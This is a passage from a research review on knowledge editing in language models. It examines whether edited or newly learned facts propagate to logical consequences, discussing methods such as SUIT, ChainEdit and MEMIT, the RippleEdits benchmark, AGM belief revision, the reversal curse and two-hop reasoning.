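Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, argue that this does not go far enough, because the new key and value can themselves contain irrelevant information. The key for "Chrome", for instance, partly encodes that it is a proper noun, as are thousands of other names. SUIT estimates what keys have in common across 10,000 entities and removes it, so the edit depends only on what is specific to Chrome. It also limits the change in the value to two directions, one that mainly favours the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old.

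The method protects neighbouring facts well. After 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in batches of 100, the model still correctly answered 74.2% of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 31.0% when the edits were made with AlphaEdit. Both methods made the intended edits successfully at least 97% of the time.

These gains do not show that a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. Park and colleagues also tested 100 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits, on which AlphaEdit scored 21.0% for logical generalization and 48.2% for the first kind of composition. They describe SUIT as competitive with or better than existing methods on this benchmark. Neither method includes a step for working out what else should change. Both aim to confine an edit more tightly, which could easily leave its consequences untouched.

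### Editing the consequences as well

The remaining option is to work out the consequences first and edit those too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with logical rules. It searches Wikidata for regularities, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse. It then uses the language model to check whether each rule generally holds, and keeps those that pass.

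Suppose the researchers want to edit a model so that Alice's father is Carol. The program finds the rule that the spouse of a person's father is that person's mother, and prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is". If the model completes this with "Mary", the program edits in together the facts that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary.

With MEMIT, adding the consequences of an edit raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 22.1% to 55.8% on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The starting scores were similarly low, so the larger model had no advantage at drawing consequences from these edits. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, also scored low without the added consequences, at 23.7% on the Llama model and 17.6% on the Qwen model. The problem is therefore not limited to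 methods that treat a layer as a memory of keys and values.

Dong and colleagues also examined whether models failed because they lacked other facts the inference required. If a question assumes that a university is in one city and the model places it in another, the model will give the wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound. To address this, the researchers made three new versions of the benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, using a variant of MEMIT that better handles several edits to the same subject. "Composition" combines the two compositionality tests.

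| Version of the questions | Logical generalization, edit alone | Logical generalization, consequences also edited | Composition, edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 | 61.5 | 33.2 |
| Only questions whose other facts the model has | 19.5 | 71.0 | 34.6 |
| Other facts replaced with the model's own answers | 19.6 | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Other facts stated in the prompt | 33.1 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

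Scores for the edit alone barely changed when the test was limited to questions for which the model knew the other necessary facts, so missing background knowledge doesn't explain why the model fails to infer the edit's consequences. This result is stronger evidence of poor integration than the original RippleEdits scores, because the model has both the new premise and the old one and still does not draw the conclusion.

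Stating the other facts in the prompt doubled the composition score, but this may exaggerate the improvement in reasoning. If a question asks for the profession of Prince's siblings and the prompt gives Carminowe's profession, the model can copy the answer without using the edit. Dong and colleagues note that the prompts similarly revealed the answers to the alias questions. Logical generalization reached only 33.1% even with this help, which they take as a sign that models do not spontaneously apply logical rules to edited knowledge.

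ChainEdit does not show that a model can integrate a new fact by itself, because the rules come from a database, a separate program decides when to apply them, and the editing method writes each conclusion into the weights as a new fact. The language model judges the rules and supplies the missing links, such as the name of Carol's spouse. It can evidently do both when asked, but it does not run through the steps on its own after an edit, so ChainEdit supplies a procedure that makes it do so.

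The rules also show that an edit's implications can be ambiguous. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should usually have the same father, but the edit doesn't specify whose father that is. Dong and colleagues point out that either person's family might have adopted the other. Their program can represent both possibilities and let the user choose. The Prince example is ambiguous in the same way. RippleEdits requires Prince's mother to stay the same when he gains a sibling, yet Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as their sibling.

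### Planning changes to a whole neighbourhood

By 2026, researchers were treating the spread of an edit to related facts and the protection of other facts as one problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured both effects for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but its answers went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

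They then compared these rates with the positions of the facts' keys. Facts whose keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key were more likely to update correctly. Updating could become less reliable when the keys were very close, because two nearly identical inputs needed different outputs. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to break if their keys were close to the edited fact's key or crowded together. The researchers stress that these are correlations, but they are what one would expect from the ROME formula, which spreads a change according to how similar the keys are, regardless of how the facts are logically related.

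Their method first lists the facts that should change along with the edit and the facts that should not. It then chooses all the new values together, rewarding those that produce the intended answers. It penalises large changes to facts whose keys lie near a protected one, and very different values for facts with similar keys. If the planned values still fail to produce the right answers, the method does not make the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests in tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

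On 839 edits to popular subjects with this model, the method scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity. The best competing scores were 63.1% and 58.7%, respectively. The method's scores include edits it refused to make, so it did not gain by skipping difficult cases. A version that made every edit still scored 66.4% for logical generalization.

These scores are not comparable with most earlier ones, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit. AlphaEdit scored 60.5% for logical generalization in this test, but only 21.0% when Park and colleagues made the main edit alone. The two tests differ in other ways too, but Dong and colleagues found a similar increase when they added the consequences to otherwise identical edits. Most of the apparent progress since 2023 therefore seems to come from supplying the consequences to the editing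 method. The planning method writes these consequences into the weights with less damage, but the network still does not derive them from the edited fact.

### Questions generated from mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) uses software to find rules in a database drawn from Wikipedia and a language model to write questions based on them. It tests three editing methods on versions of GPT-2 and reports a gap of up to 24 points between scores on questions about edited facts and scores on questions about entailed ones.

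The 24-point drop comes from fine-tuning the large version of GPT-2, which scored 24.6% on edited facts and 0.5% on entailed facts. The score measures how many words the model's answers shared with the correct ones. ROME showed a smaller drop on the same edits, from 16.4% to 8.7%, with the medium version.

These results are weak evidence about integration, because the edits mostly failed. After ROME edits, the models gave exactly the right answer to between 0% and 7.6% of questions about the edited facts themselves. Meng and colleagues had reported 99.8% for ROME on GPT-2 XL, with different questions and more lenient scoring. A model that does not give the new fact when asked can hardly be expected to draw conclusions from it, so Cohen and colleagues excluded failed edits.

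The third method, Knowledge Neurons, changes the activity of individual units that seem to encode a fact. It got 10.2% of the supposedly entailed facts exactly right on one dataset, compared with 3.4% of the edited facts, and 6.5% compared with 0% on the other. Many of the questions may not depend on the edits, which would be a simpler explanation than Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' view that the method generalises well. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, and the expected answer is "author", which GPT-2 could have learned in its original training. The expected answer to another is that Sagan studied at Cornell University, but he taught there instead.

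Even the paper's main example is not an entailment, so a model could fail it without making a logical mistake. The example changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and the expected result is that her husband's nationality changes too, because spouses typically share a citizenship.

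## Whether an edit is a fair test of the model

A low score after an edit counts against a model only if the edit gave the model a fair chance to update its other answers and those answers should change. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### The editing method and the model

An edit changes the weights until one question gets a new answer, and methods such as ROME also try to keep the edited layer's other outputs unchanged. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) describe such a change as an external modification of the model rather than a response to evidence, and conclude that norms about how to revise beliefs don't apply to it. Coherence norms, which concern how beliefs held at the same time fit together, can still apply to the edited model, regardless of how it came to have those beliefs.

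Hofweber and colleagues apply norms of rationality only to models that aim at truth. A model trained only to predict text can do its job well by reproducing the contradictions in that text, so they call it arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make these norms apply to a model. GPT-2 and GPT-J, which appear in many editing experiments, had no such training, so on this account their incoherence breaks no norm. It is still poor integration, because integration depends on whether an edit carries through to related answers, regardless of whether it ought to.

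Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give three possible reasons why an edit fails to spread to related beliefs. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be reproducing its training text instead of trying to be consistent. They also doubt that a few training steps on one answer would engage whatever ability a model might have to revise its beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and later training uses a fixed set of human judgements, so neither requires a model to adjust old beliefs to new information. Training can apparently provide part of this ability, since Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, taught models to reason from unfamiliar facts placed in a special part of the prompt.

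One reply is that the editing method shouldn't matter if the model stores each fact in a single place. If it used one record of Prince's siblings to answer every question about them, editing that record would change all the answers. When an edit changes only some of the answers, the model must be getting the others from somewhere else.

Some results for newer methods support this reply. In Park and colleagues' tests on popular subjects, edits made with AlphaEdit and SUIT carried over to every question that used another name for the subject, but to none that identified the subject by a description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The model had answered these description questions correctly before the edits, so it could probably reach the answers without using the edited weights. It may, for instance, work out who the founder is only after the edited layers, then use information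 stored in later ones. However, the test covered only 100 edits, and edits made with ROME on GPT-2 XL had carried over to more than a third of such questions.

Networks share storage between facts, but facts that share storage need not be logically related. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes edits that alter unrelated facts because their representations overlap with that of the edited fact. An edit can therefore change many other facts without updating those that logically depend on the edited one.

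The reply shows that edits can reveal something about how a model stores information, but not that the model would fail to revise its beliefs if it learned the new fact in some other way. The best way to test that is to give the same model the same facts by different methods. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried persuasive prompts, AlphaEdit edits for every clause of the description, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with it.

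To pass the tests, the model had to use the claim in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually failed after AlphaEdit edits and usually passed with the prompts or the documents, so much of the failure after targeted edits comes from the editing method. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the descriptions included some implications of each claim, and 40,000 documents have far more room to spell these out than a list of single-sentence edits.

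Training on documents did not remove every inconsistency. A model trained on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. This case fits the definition of fragmentation well, and the narrowness of targeted editing can't explain it.

### Which beliefs should change

An edit that places the Louvre in Rome doesn't specify whether the museum moved there or was always there, so it is unclear whether the model should still believe that the Louvre used to be in Paris. Hase and colleagues point out that most edits have this problem, because they come without a source, supporting evidence or a conversation to help interpret them. In another of their examples, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian or from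 the same other country, and there is no agreed way to calculate how confident the model should be that Obama is American.

The difficulty is general. The claim that the Louvre is in Rome conflicts with three other beliefs taken together: that the Louvre is in France, that Rome is in Italy, and that nothing is in both countries. Giving up any one of them removes the conflict. Most people would give up the first, but someone could keep it by supposing that Rome now belongs to France. Cohen and colleagues discuss that change as a possible edit. W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian describe a person's beliefs as a web whose core is harder to overturn than its edges, though experience could lead us to give up any part.

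The standard formal treatment is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences, and contraction removes a sentence along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains how Isaac Levi defined revision in terms of the other two operations:

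K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

To revise K by φ, the agent first stops believing that φ is false, then adds φ. The beliefs about France and Italy jointly imply that the Louvre is not in Rome, so the first step must remove at least one of them.

AGM's postulates narrow the choice without settling it. Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the revised set must include the new belief and may contain only old beliefs, the new one and whatever follows from them. It must also be consistent if the new belief is logically possible. Hase and colleagues cite a further guideline, to give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but they add that no single standard for choosing is generally accepted.

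Another AGM postulate requires logically equivalent sentences to produce the same revision. If "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, an AGM agent cannot have the reversal curse. It can't miss a ripple effect either, because its beliefs include all their own consequences. AGM therefore assumes perfect integration and leaves open only which beliefs to give up. In an editing experiment, integration is uncertain too, so a model that gives an unexpected answer may have missed a consequence, or it may have given up a different belief from the one the experimenters expected.

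The possibility that a model made a different reasonable revision doesn't excuse every failure. If an edit places the Louvre in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy, whether the museum moved or was always there, unless the model also changes where it places Rome. Whichever reasonable revision the model made, its answers should be consistent with each other.

Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty by supplying more context. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some mechanism might preserve it. Slocum and colleagues use long descriptions to settle questions like this before the test begins.

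### A test with a calculated answer

Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right revision. They used Wikidata to generate a corpus of 204 million tokens stating 100,000 facts. Some facts depended on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. They deliberately added noise by writing ten simple sentences for each fact, of which at least six gave the most common answer and the rest could give others. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this corpus from scratch, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

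They compared it with a Bayesian model, an idealised reasoner that counts the sentences supporting each claim and updates its probabilities when it receives more evidence. To find the probability of an occupation, it averages over the places where the person might have studied:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

Suppose that 70% of people from school X become architects, compared with 10% from school Y. If someone has a 5% chance of having attended X and otherwise attended Y, the probability that she is an architect is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13%. If an edit raises the chance that she attended X to 95%, the probability that she is an architect rises to 67%.

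The researchers made 5,000 edits with a method very similar to ROME, treating each as just enough evidence to make the new fact at least 95% probable. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the Bayesian model when the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
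| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

The edits changed the targeted facts without affecting other subjects, but the model's outputs almost never reflected the consequences of those changes. The average error in the model's probability for the dependent fact rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

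This result is less damaging than it looks, because the Bayesian standard is demanding. In the paper's main example, an edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied, and the Bayesian model changes her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The Bayesian model calculates her occupation only from her education, although the corpus also states her occupation directly. That is correct for a reasoner who knows how the researchers generated the corpus. But someone who had only read several sentences calling Coates a producer could reasonably still believe them after learning that she attended a different university.

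The transformer may also never have learned the link between education and occupation. It could have achieved its high score before the edit by memorising each person's occupation separately. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen a different Bayesian model and that a larger language model might do better.

Their tests of logical coherence don't depend on the link. After "Grace Stone Coates educated at", a coherent model should give a university the same probability that it gives the word "true" after the full claim and "is". The average gap between these probabilities was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. The probabilities that a claim is true and that its negation is true should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after.

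The editing method can't have caused most of this incoherence, because it was there before the edits. But the evidence comes from a very small model that, according to the researchers, did not appear to have learned what words such as "not" and "and" mean. A model that doesn't understand negation will fail the test whether or not it stores its facts in one place.

### Strict and defeasible consequences

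A conclusion follows strictly from premises if it cannot be false when they are true. It follows defeasibly if the premises give good reason to expect it, but further information could overturn it. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. Learning that it is a vertebrate should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

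Editing benchmarks mix the two. A child's parents need not be married to each other, but in their example about Alice, Dong and colleagues call it a logical inconsistency if the edited model names Carol as her father and still names Rose, who is not Carol's spouse, as her mother. The table sorts the main tests described so far.

| Test | Inference or assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization: siblings | If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is Carminowe's | Strict |
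| Logical generalization: location | A place in a city is in that city's country | Strict |
| Logical generalization: mothers | Siblings have the same mother | Defeasible |
| Subject aliasing | What is true of Prince is true of Prince Roger Nelson | Strict |
| Compositionality and other multi-hop questions | The edited fact combines with another fact | Strict, if the model keeps the other fact |
| Preservation and relation specificity | Beliefs that don't conflict with the edit stay the same | Defeasible |
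| ChainEdit's example | A person's mother is their father's spouse | Defeasible |
| Mined rules | Spouses share a citizenship | Defeasible |
| The Bayesian test | Education predicts occupation | Defeasible |

Preservation and relation specificity are defeasible because giving Prince a new sibling entails nothing about his existing ones. The old beliefs should be kept because nothing in the edit counts against them. AGM likewise assumes that beliefs should be kept unless there is a reason to give them up. This assumption is sensible, but a model that violates it has not missed an entailment.

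Some of the mined rules are weaker than the one about spouses. For example, Moteu Ngoli and colleagues list a sample rule implying that if two database entries have the same thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. This regularity may be useful in a database, but it isn't part of the meaning of any word in the question.

If only strict entailments count, we have to exclude the questions based on mined rules and the 1% score in the Bayesian test. The scores for logical generalization also become hard to interpret, because Cohen and colleagues report a single figure for the symmetry of siblinghood and rules such as the one about mothers.

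The poor results on multi-hop questions are still evidence of poor integration. The strongest come from Zhong and colleagues, whose edited models could usually state the separate facts that each question required. This rules out the explanation that the models resolved the conflict by giving up one of those facts, because they would then have stopped stating it.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) proposes a symmetry test in which a model edited to accept "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" should also accept "Canada's capital is Ottawa", and reports that ROME fails this kind of test. The inference is as strict as any in the table. But ROME's edits work in only one direction by design, so a missed reversal is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fact it had learned in another way.

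Most of the consequences that Slocum and colleagues tested were likely but not certain to follow from the new belief, so their success with documents does not settle that question. For example, a hotter oven probably costs more to maintain, but it might not. Their results show that a model can extend a new belief to related topics, but it could still miss some of the strict consequences that multi-hop and symmetry tests examine.

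## Consequences drawn from facts in the prompt and from facts learned by ordinary training

Slocum and colleagues gave a model false claims about baking. The claims affected more of the model's other answers when it got them from a prompt or from documents than when it got them from targeted edits. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for reversals, edits and questions that combine facts, keeping the fact the same and changing how the model gets it.

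### Stating the fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 their invented celebrity facts in the prompt instead of training it on them. Each prompt stated one fact, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, and asked for it in the other order. It also included three worked examples. The three larger models scored 100%, whether the fact gave the name or the description first. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% on name-first facts and 96.67% on description-first facts, missing one of 30.

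The smallest model could therefore reverse a fact in its prompt, although the largest could not reverse one stored in its weights. But the task is very easy when the fact is in the prompt. The answer is the other half of a sentence just before the question, and the worked examples show where to find it, so a model could succeed by copying.

RippleEdits is a harder test. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence before each question, without changing the model's weights, in the form "Imagine that [one person] would have been [another's mother]". This method beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The table gives LLaMA's scores, in per cent, on two of the six tests.

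| Test | Random subjects, ROME | Random subjects, prompt | Popular subjects, ROME | Popular subjects, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 54.3 | 71.1 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Relation specificity, which tests facts that should stay the same, improved more than logical generalization did, so part of the prompt's advantage is that it doesn't damage the weights. The rest seems to come from better inference, especially for popular subjects, where the logical generalization score more than doubled. The comparison isn't exact because Cohen and colleagues filtered the edits separately for each method, so the two methods' scores may cover different edits.

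Prompting did not always work. With GPT-2 and GPT-J, at most 20% of the edits in each group passed the filters, too few to report. On one of the composition tests for recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% with the prompt and 54.3% with ROME. GPT-3, the largest model, scored between 83.3% and 100% on that test across the three groups of edits, but its scores on logical generalization were only 31.0% for popular subjects and 33.3% for recent facts.

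Putting the fact in the prompt also changed the kind of mistake models made. LLaMA gave its old answer in 11% of its failures, compared with 20.5% after ROME edits, and avoided answering in 71%, compared with 45%. In a separate sample of 100 logical generalization questions, GPT-3 avoided answering 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA, which probably explains some of GPT-3's low scores. An instruction to imagine something false may make models cautious, and some of the benchmark's rules have exceptions, so not all of these evasions are failures of inference.

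### Putting the whole training set in the prompt

A single sentence in the prompt has an unfair advantage over a fact learned in training, because the model doesn't have to find it among thousands of others. To reduce this advantage, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash an entire training set as its prompt, or an eighth of the documents for the largest sets, and compared the results with fine-tuning the same model on the same data (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*).

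To test the model on the invented celebrities, Lampinen and colleagues gave it a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. The model chose the right name almost every time when the facts were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They explain that the fine-tuned model preferred names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. Those names belonged to other celebrities, whose facts appeared in both orders. This fits Coda-Forno and his colleagues' finding that a model has to have practised producing an answer. The near-zero score therefore reflects a strong preference for the wrong names, and we can't infer from it how much the model had learned about the right ones.

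In a test with invented words, the model saw 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It still did better when the comparisons were in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy with the facts in the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The model's ability to reverse a statement evidently depends partly on how familiar the words are, which would not be true of a purely formal rule.

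Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose among six possible statements about troff and yomp. It chose correctly some of the time after fine-tuning on the premises, but much more often when the premises were in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model was using word associations. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model might assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated. That conclusion is valid, but the same shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, for instance when "some" replaces "all".

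Lampinen and colleagues' richest dataset describes a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The model read about it in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone produced above-chance accuracy on reversals, an important exception to the earlier results, because the facts supported each other. If the training set contains the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another reason to connect eagles with birds. Lampinen and colleagues describe this route as associative, if not logical. The result is encouraging but ambiguous evidence of integration, because a belief can be consistent with related beliefs even if the model didn't derive it from any of them.

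Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results overall on this dataset than fine-tuning. It hardly helped when the articles stated only which larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer everything else. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Putting facts in the prompt therefore helps only if the model is good at using them.

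### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw a conclusion from its prompt, developers can have it write the conclusion down and then train on that text. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they showed the model one sentence at a time and asked for rewordings and reversals, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" for "trillips are taller than zax". In the second, they gave it the whole training set and asked it to infer what follows from one document given the others.

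On the celebrity reversals, fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences did about as well as having all the facts in the prompt, and on the hierarchy it often did better. It even improved answers to reworded questions about facts that the articles stated directly.

Splitting each document into single sentences also helped when the researchers had added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document states a fact twice in different words, the first statement makes the second easy to predict. The loss on the second statement is then small, so training on that statement changes the weights very little. When the two statements are in separate training examples, the model has to predict each without help from the other.

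Like ChainEdit, this method stores conclusions as additional facts, but here the model draws the inferences itself. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini already had the inferential ability and that ordinary fine-tuning did not use it. However, someone still has to run the procedure before the question is asked, and a consequence nobody thought to ask for may be missing.

### Information learned before it is needed

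In experiments that Blodgett published in 1929 and Tolman later extended, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When they were later put back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks generally lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" has seen the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" but generally can't give it when asked later.

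To test this, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, together with the reversals of all but 200 of those facts. Some training sequences contained both a fact and its reversal, and from these the models learned to reverse statements in their prompts. They could also recall the original facts, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero. Training on the other 19,800 reversals had not taught them to reverse stored facts. Kim and colleagues' successful models show that this outcome isn't inevitable, although their training text was about small families whose members shared names.

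A second experiment uses codebooks instead of reversals. Each of the 4,096 codebooks pairs 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some training documents define a codebook by listing its pairs, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. For certain codebooks, Lampinen and colleagues left some of the listed pairs out of every encoded message. They then gave the model the codebook's name and asked it to encode a message containing only symbols from the omitted pairs.

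The model could encode the message correctly when the codebook's definition was in the prompt, but it failed without the definition there, even though it could recite it. Both the definition and the encoding go from input symbol to output symbol, so word order does not explain the failure. In Elga and Rayo's terms, a pair of symbols is available for reciting the definition but not for encoding a message. When the model recites the list, each entry can help it produce the next, whereas encoding requires it to find one entry in the middle. This difference could account for some of the difficulty, but the difficulty is still one of access.

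Lampinen and colleagues propose retrieving the original document and putting it back in the prompt, which they compare to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. They gave the model between three and seven documents with each question, at least one of them relevant, during both training and testing. The model then did very well on the missing reversals and the codebooks. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not help much, and neither did training on more text at a time.

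Retrieval worked this well only if the model had also learned to use information within a single document. When the researchers removed the sequences that stated a fact along with its reversal, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12% even with retrieval, and about 6% in the equivalent test with codebooks. A model therefore has to learn to draw consequences from the prompt. Yihua Zhu and colleagues' models similarly learned to complete reversals in the prompt only after training on thousands of graphs.

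The researchers call their system an oracle because they choose the relevant document themselves, and they acknowledge that finding it is hard in practice. Reversals may be one of the easier cases, because a search for "Aristotle" will find "Plato taught Aristotle" regardless of the order of the names. The birthplace of a woman's husband is harder to find, because the document that states it may not mention her.

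In the same paper, the researchers tested whether association explains some apparent inferences. They built a larger version of the category hierarchy and raised the number of answer options to 64. With strong associative cues, the model generalized fairly well to reversals without retrieval. Accuracy dropped when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so that general similarity no longer revealed the answer. An above-chance score on a reversal test can therefore overstate how much a model has inferred.

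### Combining two facts learned apart

A reversal uses one stored fact, while a two-hop question requires the model to find one fact and use it to look up another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models on 693 invented chains of two facts each. In one chain, for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is where Russ's spouse was born.

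The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts from every chain, always in separate documents and in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the models also trained on the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, which gave them many examples of how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 chains.

The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the right city remained about as unlikely as a randomly chosen one throughout training. This resembles Berglund and colleagues' finding that training did not raise the probability of the reversed answer, but here the questions use every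 fact in the direction in which the models learned it.

One possible explanation is that the model stores the second fact in too early a layer. A transformer processes its layers in order, so by the time it has identified Russ's spouse as Hay, it may have passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance. They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay in a middle layer when it processed "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the chains in training but not for new ones.

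These results weaken a similar explanation, that edited models fail multi-hop questions because too few layers remain after the edited ones. The settings differ, since Balesni and colleagues taught the facts by fine-tuning, but putting the facts in suitable layers was evidently not enough for the model to combine them.

Llama answered some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts were in the same training document, but this may not have required inference. If a document says that Russ married Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, the model is trained to predict "Showing" from text that includes Russ's name. Training can then link Russ directly to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues point out. People tend to write related facts in the same document, so much of what looks like inference in large models could come from such links.

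Llama also had some success when the facts were in its prompt, mixed with those from ten other chains. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. When they trained a three-layer transformer on artificial two-hop problems, it guessed among the candidates for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

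The most informative success combined a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues adapted a design by Feng and colleagues (2025) and taught Llama only the first fact needed for each question, which was invented. One such fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the language's creator or release year, which Llama could know only from its original training. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so Llama could not have memorised the answer or learned a direct association. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, Llama answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning.

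The model could recall more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have scored roughly 65%. Its actual score implies that it did so a little less than a third of the time. This is poor integration, but it shows that transformers can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why one old fact makes such a difference, and they leave the question to future work. They suggest that the general problem lies in how the model represents the person or thing that connects the two facts. The representation that lets it produce "Hay" as an answer may not let it look up facts about her. This is very close to Wang and Sun's binding hypothesis. It might also explain the exception, because the original training text would have used "Scala" in both roles many times,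 which could have brought the two representations together. Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

### What written reasoning changes

Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem of the unnamed connecting person because it puts Hay's name in the text. It probably helped Zhong and colleagues' edited models in the same way. Each step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it.

A reversed fact offers no such intermediate step. A model trained only on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has to produce Barrington's name from the title, with no other stored fact linking the two. It could list possible directors and recall what each one directed, but this works only if Barrington is on the list. Written reasoning should therefore help most when the model has learned several facts about the person, including some from which it can recall the name.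 This may be why reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions in Calderon and colleagues' tests, which used facts from Wikipedia. Their result doesn't show that reasoning would help as much with a fact learned in only one order.

Balesni and colleagues found that leading models still answered two-hop questions about real people and things better with written reasoning than without it, though the gap may have been shrinking as models grew. The scores without reasoning are hard to interpret because the training text may contain the answers to the combined questions. Larger models could be improving because they remember more of those answers, because they combine facts better, or both.

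### Which stored facts a model can use

In most of these successes, either the prompt contained the premises or the training text connected the question with its answer. Neither condition explains Llama's 20%, so how a model stores a fact must also matter.

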